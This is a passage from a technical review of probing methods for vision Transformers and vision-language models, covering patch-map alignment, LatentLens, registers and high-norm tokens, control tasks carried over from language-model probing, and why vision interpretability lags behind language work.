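Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss, reversed the map of a ViT-B/16 without making the model a bad classifier. Li and colleagues' pairwise probe worked best on DINOv2-Large, so that network's patch tokens contain plenty of object information that this readout mostly misses.

Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The four inverted classifiers stayed inverted when the researchers compared only the vectors' directions, not their lengths. For most networks they read the second-to-last layer, because training does affect the patch tokens there, but reading the last layer gave the same categories. A CLIP-type model they trained with a different loss was also inverted.

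*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reported that CLIP's maps favour the background, and later work tried to correct this. Schaffer and colleagues argue that it may not need correcting. They prove that a toy Transformer can give exactly the same optimal answers whether its map is aligned, inverted or almost absent.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose each patch holds a number x for how much it looks like an elephant, with x = 4 on the elephant and x = 1 on the background. Attention multiplies these numbers by α and adds them up in the CLS token, and the output layer divides by α. The example leaves out anything attention adds to the patches themselves.

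| α | Output for CLS | Output layer on elephant patch | Output layer on background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | −4 | −1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The network outputs 5 in every row, so the training loss is the same for all of them. A linear probe trained on the patches could learn to multiply by −1 in the second row.

The proof doesn't explain why real CLIP models are inverted. To look for causes, Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs on images of an object surrounded by noise. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied less than the background and inverted when it varied more. CLIP-type models, however, were most often aligned when the two varied about equally. Different random starting weights could lead to different kinds of map even with the same data.

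This doesn't overturn Vilas and colleagues' results, since most of their networks belong to families that Schaffer and colleagues found to be aligned. But it means a low patch score in a new network is not evidence that the patch lacks class information.

### Image tokens inside a language model

In a vision-language model, a small connector passes image tokens from the ViT to the language model, where researchers can read each token using the language model's full vocabulary. These readouts describe the language model's layers, not the ViT's.

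*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the logit lens decodes image tokens into fitting words in the late layers of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The layer at which fitting words first appear varies. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image tokens covering a plate gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward, while for other objects "hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers.

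Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) suspected in *LatentLens* that the vocabulary was the wrong thing to compare hidden states with. The logit lens compares a hidden state with vectors for predicting the next word, so it can return text that might come next. For an image token showing the printed word "couch", it returned "es" and "potato", which could continue the word as "couches" or "couch potato".

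LatentLens compares image tokens with words in context instead. The researchers ran nearly three million image captions through the language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers. For each image token, they then found the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity. A token covering part of a tower might match "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

They tested 15 vision-language models. In nine of them, they had trained only the connector, between one of three vision networks (CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP) and one of three language models. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the image region. These are the averages over all models and layers:

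| Comparison | Image tokens with a fitting word |
|---|---|
| LatentLens | 68% |
| Input vocabulary | 32% |
| Output vocabulary (logit lens) | 24% |

GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with those of human judges (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the standard was lenient because a word also counted if it described something elsewhere in the image. The gap between the methods is more informative than the 68% figure, since all three were allowed five tries and scored by the same judge.

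DINOv2's tokens were also readable, even though DINOv2 is trained without text. Image tokens entering the language model were often most similar to text representations from its middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16, which explains why comparing them with the input vocabulary misses so much.

LatentLens can also fail, and its scores dropped sharply in some layers of three of the models. In an update from November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced this to a few stored states that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the image showed. After they rescaled each dimension to a standard mean and spread, about 50% to 80% of tokens in these models were readable at every layer. The earlier drops therefore came from the comparison, not from a loss of information in the models.

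### Properties without a word

A vocabulary readout is unlikely to show whether a token encodes its position, because no single word names the upper left corner of a picture. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) looked for properties like position with independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the tokens' values are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Researchers need labels only afterwards, to interpret the directions.

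One study ran 740 photographs through Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 and extracted 740 directions from the image tokens at each layer of the language model. A direction counted as object-selective if most of the 100 tokens with the highest values along it showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if all 100 came from nearly the same place in the image.

Some directions picked out broccoli or zebras, others the upper left or lower right of the image, and a few picked out black regions on different kinds of objects. Object-selective directions were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle. In the late layers, they became more common again in LLaVA and Gemma, but in Qwen position-selective directions became more common instead.

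A drop in these counts does not show that a model has lost the information, which could be spread over several directions. Kitano and colleagues give only examples for colour, without counts, and did not test whether changing any of these directions affects the models' answers.

### Costs and blind spots

The table compares what each method requires and what it can miss.

| Method | What researchers have to prepare | Main blind spot |
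|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled images and a classifier for each layer | Can read information the model ignores |
| Model's own output layer | Nothing, if the model has one | Misses anything outside its classes or encoded in other directions |
| Tuned lens | A correction for each layer, without labels | Limited to the model's own outputs |
| LatentLens | Hidden states for a large set of captions | Depends on the captions and on how similarity is measured |
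| Independent components | A fit for each layer, and labels to interpret it | Misses properties spread over several directions |

Reading hidden states without probes can avoid a lot of training. For a 12-layer ViT with 49 patches and a CLS token, a separate probe for every position and layer would mean training 600 classifiers, while Vilas and colleagues' readout needs only one pass over the test images. LatentLens takes about two hours of GPU time to process the captions for each language model, and the results take up 26 gigabytes. Keeping only 1% of the stored states reduces this to about 250 megabytes. In a smaller test, LatentLens found fitting words for 67% of tokens with this reduced set, compared with 72% with the full set.

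Schaffer and colleagues' results reduce the advantage for patch maps. They recommend checking each network for alignment before trusting its maps. This check requires images with outlined objects, which take more work to label than images with a class name.

Apart from the normalization before it, a classifier's output layer is a linear probe whose weights the model learned for the last layer. Training a probe on an earlier layer could produce those same weights or better ones, so with enough data the probe should predict the class at least as well. Higher probe accuracy is therefore expected, and is little evidence of which method better describes the network. If the model's own output layer can already predict the class from an earlier layer, that is somewhat better evidence that the information is in a form the model could use, though it doesn't show that the model uses it. *PatchLens*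 (2026) notes that in language models, later layers may overwrite what the lens finds, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top words.

Probes are also still needed for properties that a model's output doesn't express. An ImageNet classifier has no output for depth or for whether two patches belong to the same object. CLIP can compare an image with any phrase, but a readout based on that comparison would mostly miss which colour goes with which shape, even though linear probes can recover this from the same embedding.

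## Methods from language-model probing: what carries over to images

From 2019 on, researchers studying language models developed stricter probing methods that test how much a probe learns by itself and whether the model uses what the probe finds. Most of these methods need only vectors and labels, so they also work on a ViT. The difficulties come from assuming that the same tokens recur across the data and that each token describes the part of the input it came from. Both assumptions often fail for images.

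### The order of steps in BERT

BERT is a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) measured how deep in the network different kinds of grammar and meaning become readable to a probe. The eight tasks included naming a word's part of speech and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe received only the vectors for the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

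For each task, the probe read a weighted sum of all the layers:

h = γ Σ sₗhₗ

Here hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, the weights sₗ add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. The average depth, Σ l·sₗ, shows which part of the network the probe relies on most.

They also trained a series of probes that could read layer l and all earlier layers. If Δₗ is the gain in score from adding layer l, the expected layer is

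Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

For example, if the score is 50 at the input, 70 with layer 1 and 80 from layer 2 onward, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10)/30, or about 1.3.

By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, who did what to whom, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then as an organisation after identifying it as the one being beaten.

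In an image, a region of patches can take the place of a phrase. Zhan and colleagues probed pairs of regions one layer at a time, while Ciernik and colleagues' fusion probe learned weights over all the layers of a ViT. A closer copy of the BERT study would add layers one by one and use a single set of photographs with labels for textures, parts, objects and relations. The results would be harder to interpret, because language software had long processed text in a standard order of steps, while vision has only a looser progression from edges and textures to objects.

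### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech. "Dog", for example, might get tag 12 in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

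These are results in percent for ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network can memorize far more. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because words are easier to recognize there.

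Probes on pairs of tokens can also memorize a lot. Hewitt and Liang used a probe to predict which word another word depends on. It multiplies the two words' vectors, much like Li and colleagues' quadratic probe for patches, and reached 89.0% accuracy on the real task and 82.4% on a random version.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that assigning each word a fixed random tag can make the task trivial, since a lookup table would solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from an untrained model, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

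### What counts as the same patch?

Test sentences mostly reuse words from the training sentences, but two patches from different photographs are hardly ever identical. Suppose a probe has to sort patches into sky, water, grass and road. A researcher could give every patch its own random label, or group similar patches into clusters and give each cluster one:

| Patch | Real label | Random label per patch | Random label per cluster |
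|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blue, training photo 1 | Sky | Grass | Road |
| Plain blue, training photo 2 | Water | Sky | Road |
| Fine green texture, training photo 3 | Grass | Road | Sky |
| Plain blue, test photo | Sky | Water | Road |

If each patch gets its own random label, nothing in the training photos helps a probe label the test photo. Every probe will therefore score about 25% on the control, however much it can memorize, so selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) shows this effect. It gave every token a random label, and control accuracy stayed near chance throughout. Between two points in one layer, accuracy on one group of tasks rose by 26.71 points and selectivity by 26.70.

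Researchers have run this kind of control on ViTs. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels of 1,000 classes among images, and probes at every layer of three ViTs then scored between 0.02% and 0.20% (chance is 0.1%). Shuffled or random labels also gave low scores in two studies of vision-language models, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) and *To See or To Please* (2026). This control can reveal errors such as test images that also appear in the training set, but it can't show how much a probe memorizes. *Response Wide Shut?* nevertheless cites Hewitt and Liang's work as the basis for its control.

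With a random label per cluster, the probe can learn that plain blue means "road" and apply this to the test photo. Some invented figures show the difference this makes:

| Probe | Real labels | Per patch | Selectivity | Per cluster | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 | 25 | 65 | 50 | 40 |
| Large neural network | 91 | 25 | 66 | 85 | 6 |

Only the cluster labels reveal that the large network could have memorized its way to a high score.

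Clusters made from the activations of the layer being probed will be easy to recognize by construction. Clusters made from pixels avoid this problem and can stay the same for every layer, but they may be harder to recognize in late layers, where tokens hold less detail about their pixels.

Random labels could also be assigned by position in the grid. Each of the 196 positions recurs in every image, so these labels would measure how far a probe can rely on location. Artificial images come closest to text, because a fixed set of objects can recur almost exactly, as the 256 patch-aligned objects do in Lepori and colleagues' experiments. A label that describes the whole image has no obvious equivalent of a word to attach to. Belinkov notes the same problem for properties of whole sentences.

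### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and use it to compress the next batch. The total is

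L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next batch of labels | activations)

where K is the number of classes, t₁ is the size of the first batch, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the next one. If a layer encodes a property in a simple way, the probe needs few examples to learn it and the total is small.

Take 1,000 images in four classes. Without a probe, each label costs 2 bits, or 2,000 bits in all. Two layers might compare like this:

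| Labels | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, without a probe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Next 400 | 200 bits | 600 bits |
| Last 500 | 250 bits | 250 bits |
| Total | 650 bits | 1,050 bits |

The probes do equally well on the last batch, but the one on layer B needed more examples to get there.

On ELMo's input layer, description length separated real parts of speech from Hewitt and Liang's random tags more consistently than accuracy did. With a neural-network probe, the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The same probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. Across ten probe settings for that layer, the real tags always had the shorter description length, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight.

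This procedure doesn't depend on words, so it should work on a ViT unchanged. It would be useful for comparing modules of different widths, such as the feedforward activation and the residual stream. Voita and Titov also describe a version that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. They note that on two small image datasets, Blier and Ollivier found that approach much worse than sending labels in batches, so batches are the safer choice for images.

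The main drawback is the amount of training, since the batches that Voita and Titov used require ten probes for each layer. Their first batch was 0.1% of the data. For ImageNet, that would be about 1,300 images, or roughly one per class, so a larger first batch would make more sense.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs a property by removing it. They repeatedly trained a linear probe and removed the directions it relied on, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with its performance after removing the same number of random directions.

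The table gives results in percent for BERT's last layer, which represents each token with 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
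| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical link, 41 kinds | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite accurately, but removing this information from BERT did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical links is harder to interpret, because the procedure left only 30 directions and even removing random directions destroyed most of BERT's ability.

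Tenney and colleagues could read parts of speech from early layers, but in the erasure study, removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12 when the words were visible. The two studies used BERT networks of different sizes, so their layers don't match exactly. Still, a property can become readable long before the layer where removing it matters most.

Elazar and colleagues note that the inputs could be images instead of words. Researchers can measure how erasing a property changes the class predictions of a ViT trained on labels, and for MAE or DINOv2 they could use the training loss. A large number of labels is a bigger obstacle. A probe for 1,000 classes has 1,000 rows of weights, enough to span all 768 dimensions of a ViT-Base token, so the first round of removal could erase the whole token. Erasure is therefore better suited to properties with few values, such as left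 or right.

The researcher would also have to erase the property from every token, because attention could otherwise copy it back. Even then, later layers might rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Sanghavi came close to this method by removing a depth direction from a ViT, but did not measure the effect on the ViT's own output.

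### Bounds and control datasets

Belinkov's review recommends comparing a probe with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound can come from an untrained network, and the upper bound from people or from a model trained specifically for the task. Both work for images. Uselis and colleagues probed an untrained network, and Adeli and colleagues compared their probes with students.

For properties of whole sentences, the review recommends control datasets in which the property never varies, as in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment. For a ViT, researchers could render scenes always lit from the left, train the network on them, then probe it for the direction of light in new scenes. This would be very expensive for a network like CLIP but feasible for a small ViT. Koishigarina and colleagues' control networks, which they trained with no reward for linking colours to objects, served a similar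 purpose.

### Patch tokens that stop describing their patch

Probes on patch tokens usually assume that each token describes its own part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 network break this assumption. These high-norm tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens. They occur mostly in plain background areas and start to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

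The researchers trained linear probes on single tokens from this network, with the following accuracies in percent:

| Property | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

High-norm tokens hold less information than other tokens about their own position and much more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognize patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store global information.

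This can mislead a probe. A probe on a patch of sky might identify the type of car below it. If a researcher averages the patch tokens without rescaling them, the 2% that are ten times as long make up about a fifth of the total length. In a pairwise probe, about 5% of random pairs would include at least one such token.

Patch tokens still carry some information about the whole image after the high-norm ones are left out. A probe on a single ordinary patch token predicted the ImageNet class correctly about two thirds of the time.

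### Registers and other remedies

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training ViTs with registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and the network can use for storage. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but they used four in most experiments. With registers, the score of a method for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on DINOv2 features but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% on OpenCLIP features.

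Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons seem to drive the formation of high-norm tokens in a ViT-B/16 version of OpenCLIP. Without retraining the network, they could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the image, or to an extra token outside it, by changing where these neurons were active. A linear probe on that extra token in DINOv2-Large reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as on the original high-norm tokens and above the 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image. Switching the neurons off instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs a token to hold this information.

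*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed high-norm tokens in large networks but also found them in small ones, including the base version of OpenCLIP. In DINOv2-Large, some patches that drew a lot of attention from the CLS token did not have high norms. The safest check is therefore to measure token norms in each network, whatever its size, and report probe results with and without the highest-norm tokens.

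Researchers are still studying what high-norm tokens contain. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) linked them mostly to texture and background, and linked registers to objects and other high-level content. But they studied DINOv2-Small, where Darcet's team had found no high-norm tokens, and selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms at layer 8, which may have been ordinary patches. Removing the five most active features from the registers changed the network's output far more than removing the five most active from the selected patch tokens. However, removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect as removing the five most active, so the result is weak evidence of what those features represent.

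Registers themselves can be worth probing. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a network that uses them to pass information between images and keeps them for later tasks. Odonnat and colleagues left registers out when they averaged patch tokens, which suits a study of patches but would miss anything stored only in the registers. In a network without registers, the average would still include high-norm patch tokens.

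### Which methods carry over

| Method | Does it carry over to ViTs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Combining layers to find the order of steps | With changes | Regions can replace phrases, but the steps have no standard order |
| Random label per word | With changes | Needs clusters, grid positions or recurring artificial objects |
| Random label per image or patch | Only as a check for errors | Every probe scores at chance, however much it can memorize |
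| Description length | Should carry over, but Voita and Titov tested it only on text | Needs only activations and labels |
| Erasing a property | With changes | Needs a property with few values, removal from every token and an output to measure |
| Untrained networks and human accuracy as bounds | Yes | Researchers have used both with vision networks |
| Control datasets | With changes | Requires training a new ViT on images where the property never varies |
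| Adding a probe's direction | Yes | It reliably changed a fine-tuned CLIP's judgments at one layer |
| Logit lens | With changes | Some accurate ViTs give the background higher scores than the object |
| Language recipe for choosing a module | No | The second normalization was usually best in language, the feedforward activation in vision |
| Treating a token as a description of its own part of the input | Fails for high-norm tokens | They lose local detail and store information about the whole image |

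## Why probing of vision Transformers trails probing of language models

Researchers have often probed vision Transformers, but mostly for class labels. Fewer vision studies than language studies probe for other properties, use strict controls or test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The most convincing explanation is that images have no agreed equivalent of words and grammar. A lack of tools and AI safety's focus on language models probably limited intervention experiments more than probing.

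### What lags, and by how much

Work on vision models does not trail in the number of probes. In a November 2026 study, Odonnat and colleagues ran more probes on vision models than on language models, but all the vision probes classified images.

In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) describe a "substantial gap" between research on language models and research on models that combine images with text. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a network.) They base this on a review of methods, not a count of papers, and they don't cover image-only networks such as DINOv2. No survey seems to have counted probing papers in the two fields.

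The proceedings of the 2025 workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, list 11 papers. Convolutional networks appear in three of the titles, vision Transformers in two, and probing in none. This suggests a small field, but one workshop isn't enough to measure the gap with language models.

Dates give a rough idea of the delay:

| Method | Language | Vision |
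|---|---|---|
| A set of probing tasks for whole sentences or images | 2018 | 2021 |
| Erasing a property to see whether performance falls | 2020 | 2022 |
| Reading hidden states through the model's output layer | 2020 | 2023 |
| Automatic search for the connections a Transformer needs | 2023 | 2026 |

The vision work came two or three years later in each case, though these may not be the earliest examples in either field. The 2021 and 2022 vision studies used ResNets, not ViTs.

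Vision research has sometimes been ahead of language research. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers in 2016, and a year later the Network Dissection method matched single neurons in image networks to labelled concepts. In 2020, researchers traced circuits (parts of a network that together produce a behaviour) in a convolutional network, before others did so in language models.

Images were just as hard to describe in words when researchers studied convolutional networks, so some of the delay must come from the change of architecture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* that ViTs are harder to understand than convolutional networks because their neurons more often respond to several unrelated things and attention obscures the flow of information. Researchers have also had less time to study ViTs, which appeared two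 years after BERT.

### Features that are hard to name

Kim and colleagues give three reasons why vision models are harder to interpret than language models. Many features in vision models are hard to describe in words, images have far more tokens than the sentences used in comparable language studies, and vision models often lack clearly defined tasks.

They found their features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few active parts. For an activation x, the calculation is

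z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training requires no labels, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

The team did this by hand for 200 features per layer in CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on class labels, about 6,600 features in all. Early layers had many features for colours and lines, and later layers had more for objects. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the patch grid. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret and had features for concepts such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

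These results also weaken the argument, because Kim and colleagues found features they could interpret in every layer. They note that the middle layers of language models are hard to interpret too.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that matching parts of a network to concepts, and checking the match, is harder with continuous images than with discrete text. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used more than 15,000 responses to test how well people could understand the features of six ViTs. Features from general-purpose models were harder to understand than those from label-trained ViTs of the same size. Interpretability therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on the kind of data, but the study did not include language models for comparison.

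Automatically naming what activates neurons might help. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (Sonia Joseph, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4o was asked to do this for one neuron. The neuron responded to tree branches in the background, but GPT-4o named the birds and other animals in front of them. A reader later reported that Claude 3.5 had identified the branches. At least some of the difficulty therefore lay with the model doing the naming, and newer models may do better.

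Naming features is a smaller problem for probes than for sparse autoencoders, because the researcher chooses the property and supplies the labels. A probe for position, for instance, needs only the patch coordinates as labels. Naming may still narrow the research, because people tend to probe for properties they already have words for.

### Hundreds of patches

A ViT with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches, while a 15-word sentence has 105 pairs of words. Tracing how every token affects every other token in a ViT therefore produces circuits too large for a person to read.

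Kim and colleagues avoided this by averaging each feature over all the tokens. This made the calculation about 200 times faster, so computing a circuit took a few seconds per image. In a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green mattered most up to layer 5. Features for round shapes appeared at layer 6, and one specific to Granny Smiths appeared at layer 9.

They tested the circuits by keeping only the selected features and measuring how much of the model's score for the correct class remained. Averaged over circuit sizes, 94.1% remained for the label-trained ViT and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with 30.2% and 27.0% for randomly chosen features. The circuits can also reveal shortcuts. One showed that the ViT used graffiti to recognize freight cars. Removing shortcut features in seven classes made the ViT better at telling the real object from the shortcut, with almost no loss of accuracy.

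However, averaging discards the location of each feature, so a circuit of this kind could be just an unordered collection of concepts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some interactions between tokens may matter, particularly those with the CLS token.

Researchers can partly choose the number of tokens. A CLIP network with 32-pixel patches uses about 50 tokens per image, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens of text. Language researchers keep circuits manageable by studying short sentences, and vision researchers can use larger patches or simpler pictures, as Lepori and colleagues did. For a probe that uses one token or an average, extra patches mainly add data to store.

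### Tasks that nobody has defined

Researchers who study language models often choose a narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They can change the subject from singular to plural and see which parts of the network change the verb. Vision models have a broad task, such as recognizing zebras, and the network may use stripes in one photograph and the shape of the head in another. Averaging over both photographs could produce a circuit that doesn't describe how the network recognizes the zebra in either one.

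Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, built a visual version of the word swap. They used a dataset of paired images, with and without a main object such as a zebra. Software had made the second image by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background. They then searched for the connections between attention heads and feedforward networks that the ViT needs to recognize the object's class.

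For a component v, the altered input is

input to v = Σ [cᵤ rᵤ(x) + (1 − cᵤ) rᵤ(x̃)]

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the same image without the object, and rᵤ is what an earlier component u adds to the residual stream. If the connection from u to v is in the circuit, cᵤ is 1 and v receives the value of rᵤ from x. Otherwise cᵤ is 0 and v receives the value from x̃. The search tries removing one connection at a time and leaves it out if the score for the correct class barely changes.

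The circuits were up to ten times smaller than those from earlier methods. The researchers also found circuits behind typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes CLIP misclassify it, and used those circuits to correct the mistakes. Most vision probing studies lack such interventions on the model's own output.

This makes the lack of tasks less of an obstacle, though removing an object from a photograph is still less precise than changing a word. Filling in the background may leave the object's shadow behind or remove other useful clues. Artificial images offer more control, as in Lepori and colleagues' colour swaps.

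### No shared words or grammar

Text comes divided into words, and linguists had labelled large collections of it for parts of speech and grammatical structure long before anyone probed BERT. Images have no comparable units. In *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing*, Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) considered this the main reason probing had been little used in computer vision.

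They tried to create the missing words by dividing each image into small regions of similar pixels, using an image classifier to compute a vector for each region, and clustering the vectors into a vocabulary of 100 "visual words". Similar regions in different photographs then counted as the same word.

With this vocabulary, they adapted four language probing tasks. One probe had to identify which visual words an image contained, for example, and another had to detect whether a region had been swapped for one from another image. They tested four ResNet-50 networks pretrained without labels:

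| Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Identifying visual words (AUC, %) | Detecting a swapped region (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6 | 79.0 | 55.9 |
| SimCLR v2 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 62.5 |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 76.1 | 53.0 |

SwAV was best at ImageNet classes but worst at both other tasks, so a ranking by class labels can miss real differences. However, the vocabulary is less neutral than a grammar, because another team could get different words by using a different network to supply the vectors or by clustering them differently.

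The same group tested whether the information in visual words matters for classification in *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2022). They erased individual words from the networks' final vectors and trained new ImageNet classifiers on what remained. How well a probe could read a word correlated only weakly (0.14 to 0.52) with how much erasing that word hurt accuracy. Like Li and colleagues' shuffling test, this experiment shows only what a newly trained classifier needs.

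The best objection is that vision researchers have labelled data, including the object outlines in ADE20K and COCO, depth measurements, and the labelled concepts used in Network Dissection. A probe also doesn't always need many labels. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on 400 images per question. Lin and colleagues call the need for labelled data the main drawback of linear probing, but that drawback applies to language models as well.

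These datasets still lack a standard set of levels between a patch and a whole scene, and many properties have no labels. Sonia Joseph gives the example of object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when hidden, which video datasets rarely label. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues later worked around the missing labels for V-JEPA 2 by using videos already sorted into physically possible and impossible events.

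Another way around the problem is to turn language into images. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) rendered words and phrases as pictures in different fonts and sizes, which let them use existing language labels to probe CLIP, DINO and MAE networks with about a billion parameters each. An earlier paper, *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties* (2021), proposed probing tasks for combined representations of images and text, but described the work as "not quite there yet".

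In CLIP, probes could read letters in early layers, grammatical properties most clearly in the middle layers, and meaning most clearly in the deepest. A classifier trained on photographs of objects began to recognize their written names, and vice versa, only in the last tenth of the network. In DINO and MAE models of the same size, this transfer stayed near chance in every layer.

The study also included a control designed for images. A probe might guess a word's length from how much of the picture the word fills, so Karki and colleagues replaced each word with a blank rectangle of the same width and subtracted the score a probe could get from the rectangles. This works well for written words, but it doesn't give researchers an equivalent of grammar for photographs.

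### Missing tools and trained weights

In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) blame the slow progress on vision models partly on a lack of software and trained models. Researchers studying language models already had tools such as TransformerLens, which lets them record or change activations anywhere in a network. Prisma does the same for more than 75 image and video Transformers and keeps TransformerLens's naming conventions, so researchers can move easily between the two.

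The toolkit also includes more than 80 sets of trained weights for sparse autoencoders and related methods, covering every layer of the base versions of CLIP and DINO. It has tools for circuit analysis and the logit lens, and tiny ViTs with one to four layers for testing ideas with little compute.

A lack of tools does not explain the shortage of probes well. A linear probe needs no special software, and Raghu and colleagues were already probing ViTs layer by layer in 2021. Tools matter more for interventions, and Prisma has already made some of that work easier. Żukowska and colleagues used it to adapt two language-model methods for comparison with their own.

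Even with better software, language methods may not work on images. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues used Prisma and found that a sparse autoencoder on CLIP needed more than 500 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in a small GPT-2. They suggest that images may contain more information per token, or that training methods designed for language may not suit vision.

### Probes as a way to score networks

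Vision researchers mostly use linear probes to find out which network has the best features, and this may have discouraged them from asking what information those features contain. This explanation is inferred from how vision and language researchers use probes, and nobody has tested it.

The history of language probing offers some support. According to Belinkov, the researchers who began it in 2015 wanted to test word vectors in more detail than they could by measuring the performance of larger systems that used them. A 2016 study of machine translation examined what kind of syntax a network had learned, and how much. In vision, ImageNet accuracy was already a goal in its own right, so researchers had less reason to look for a more detailed test.

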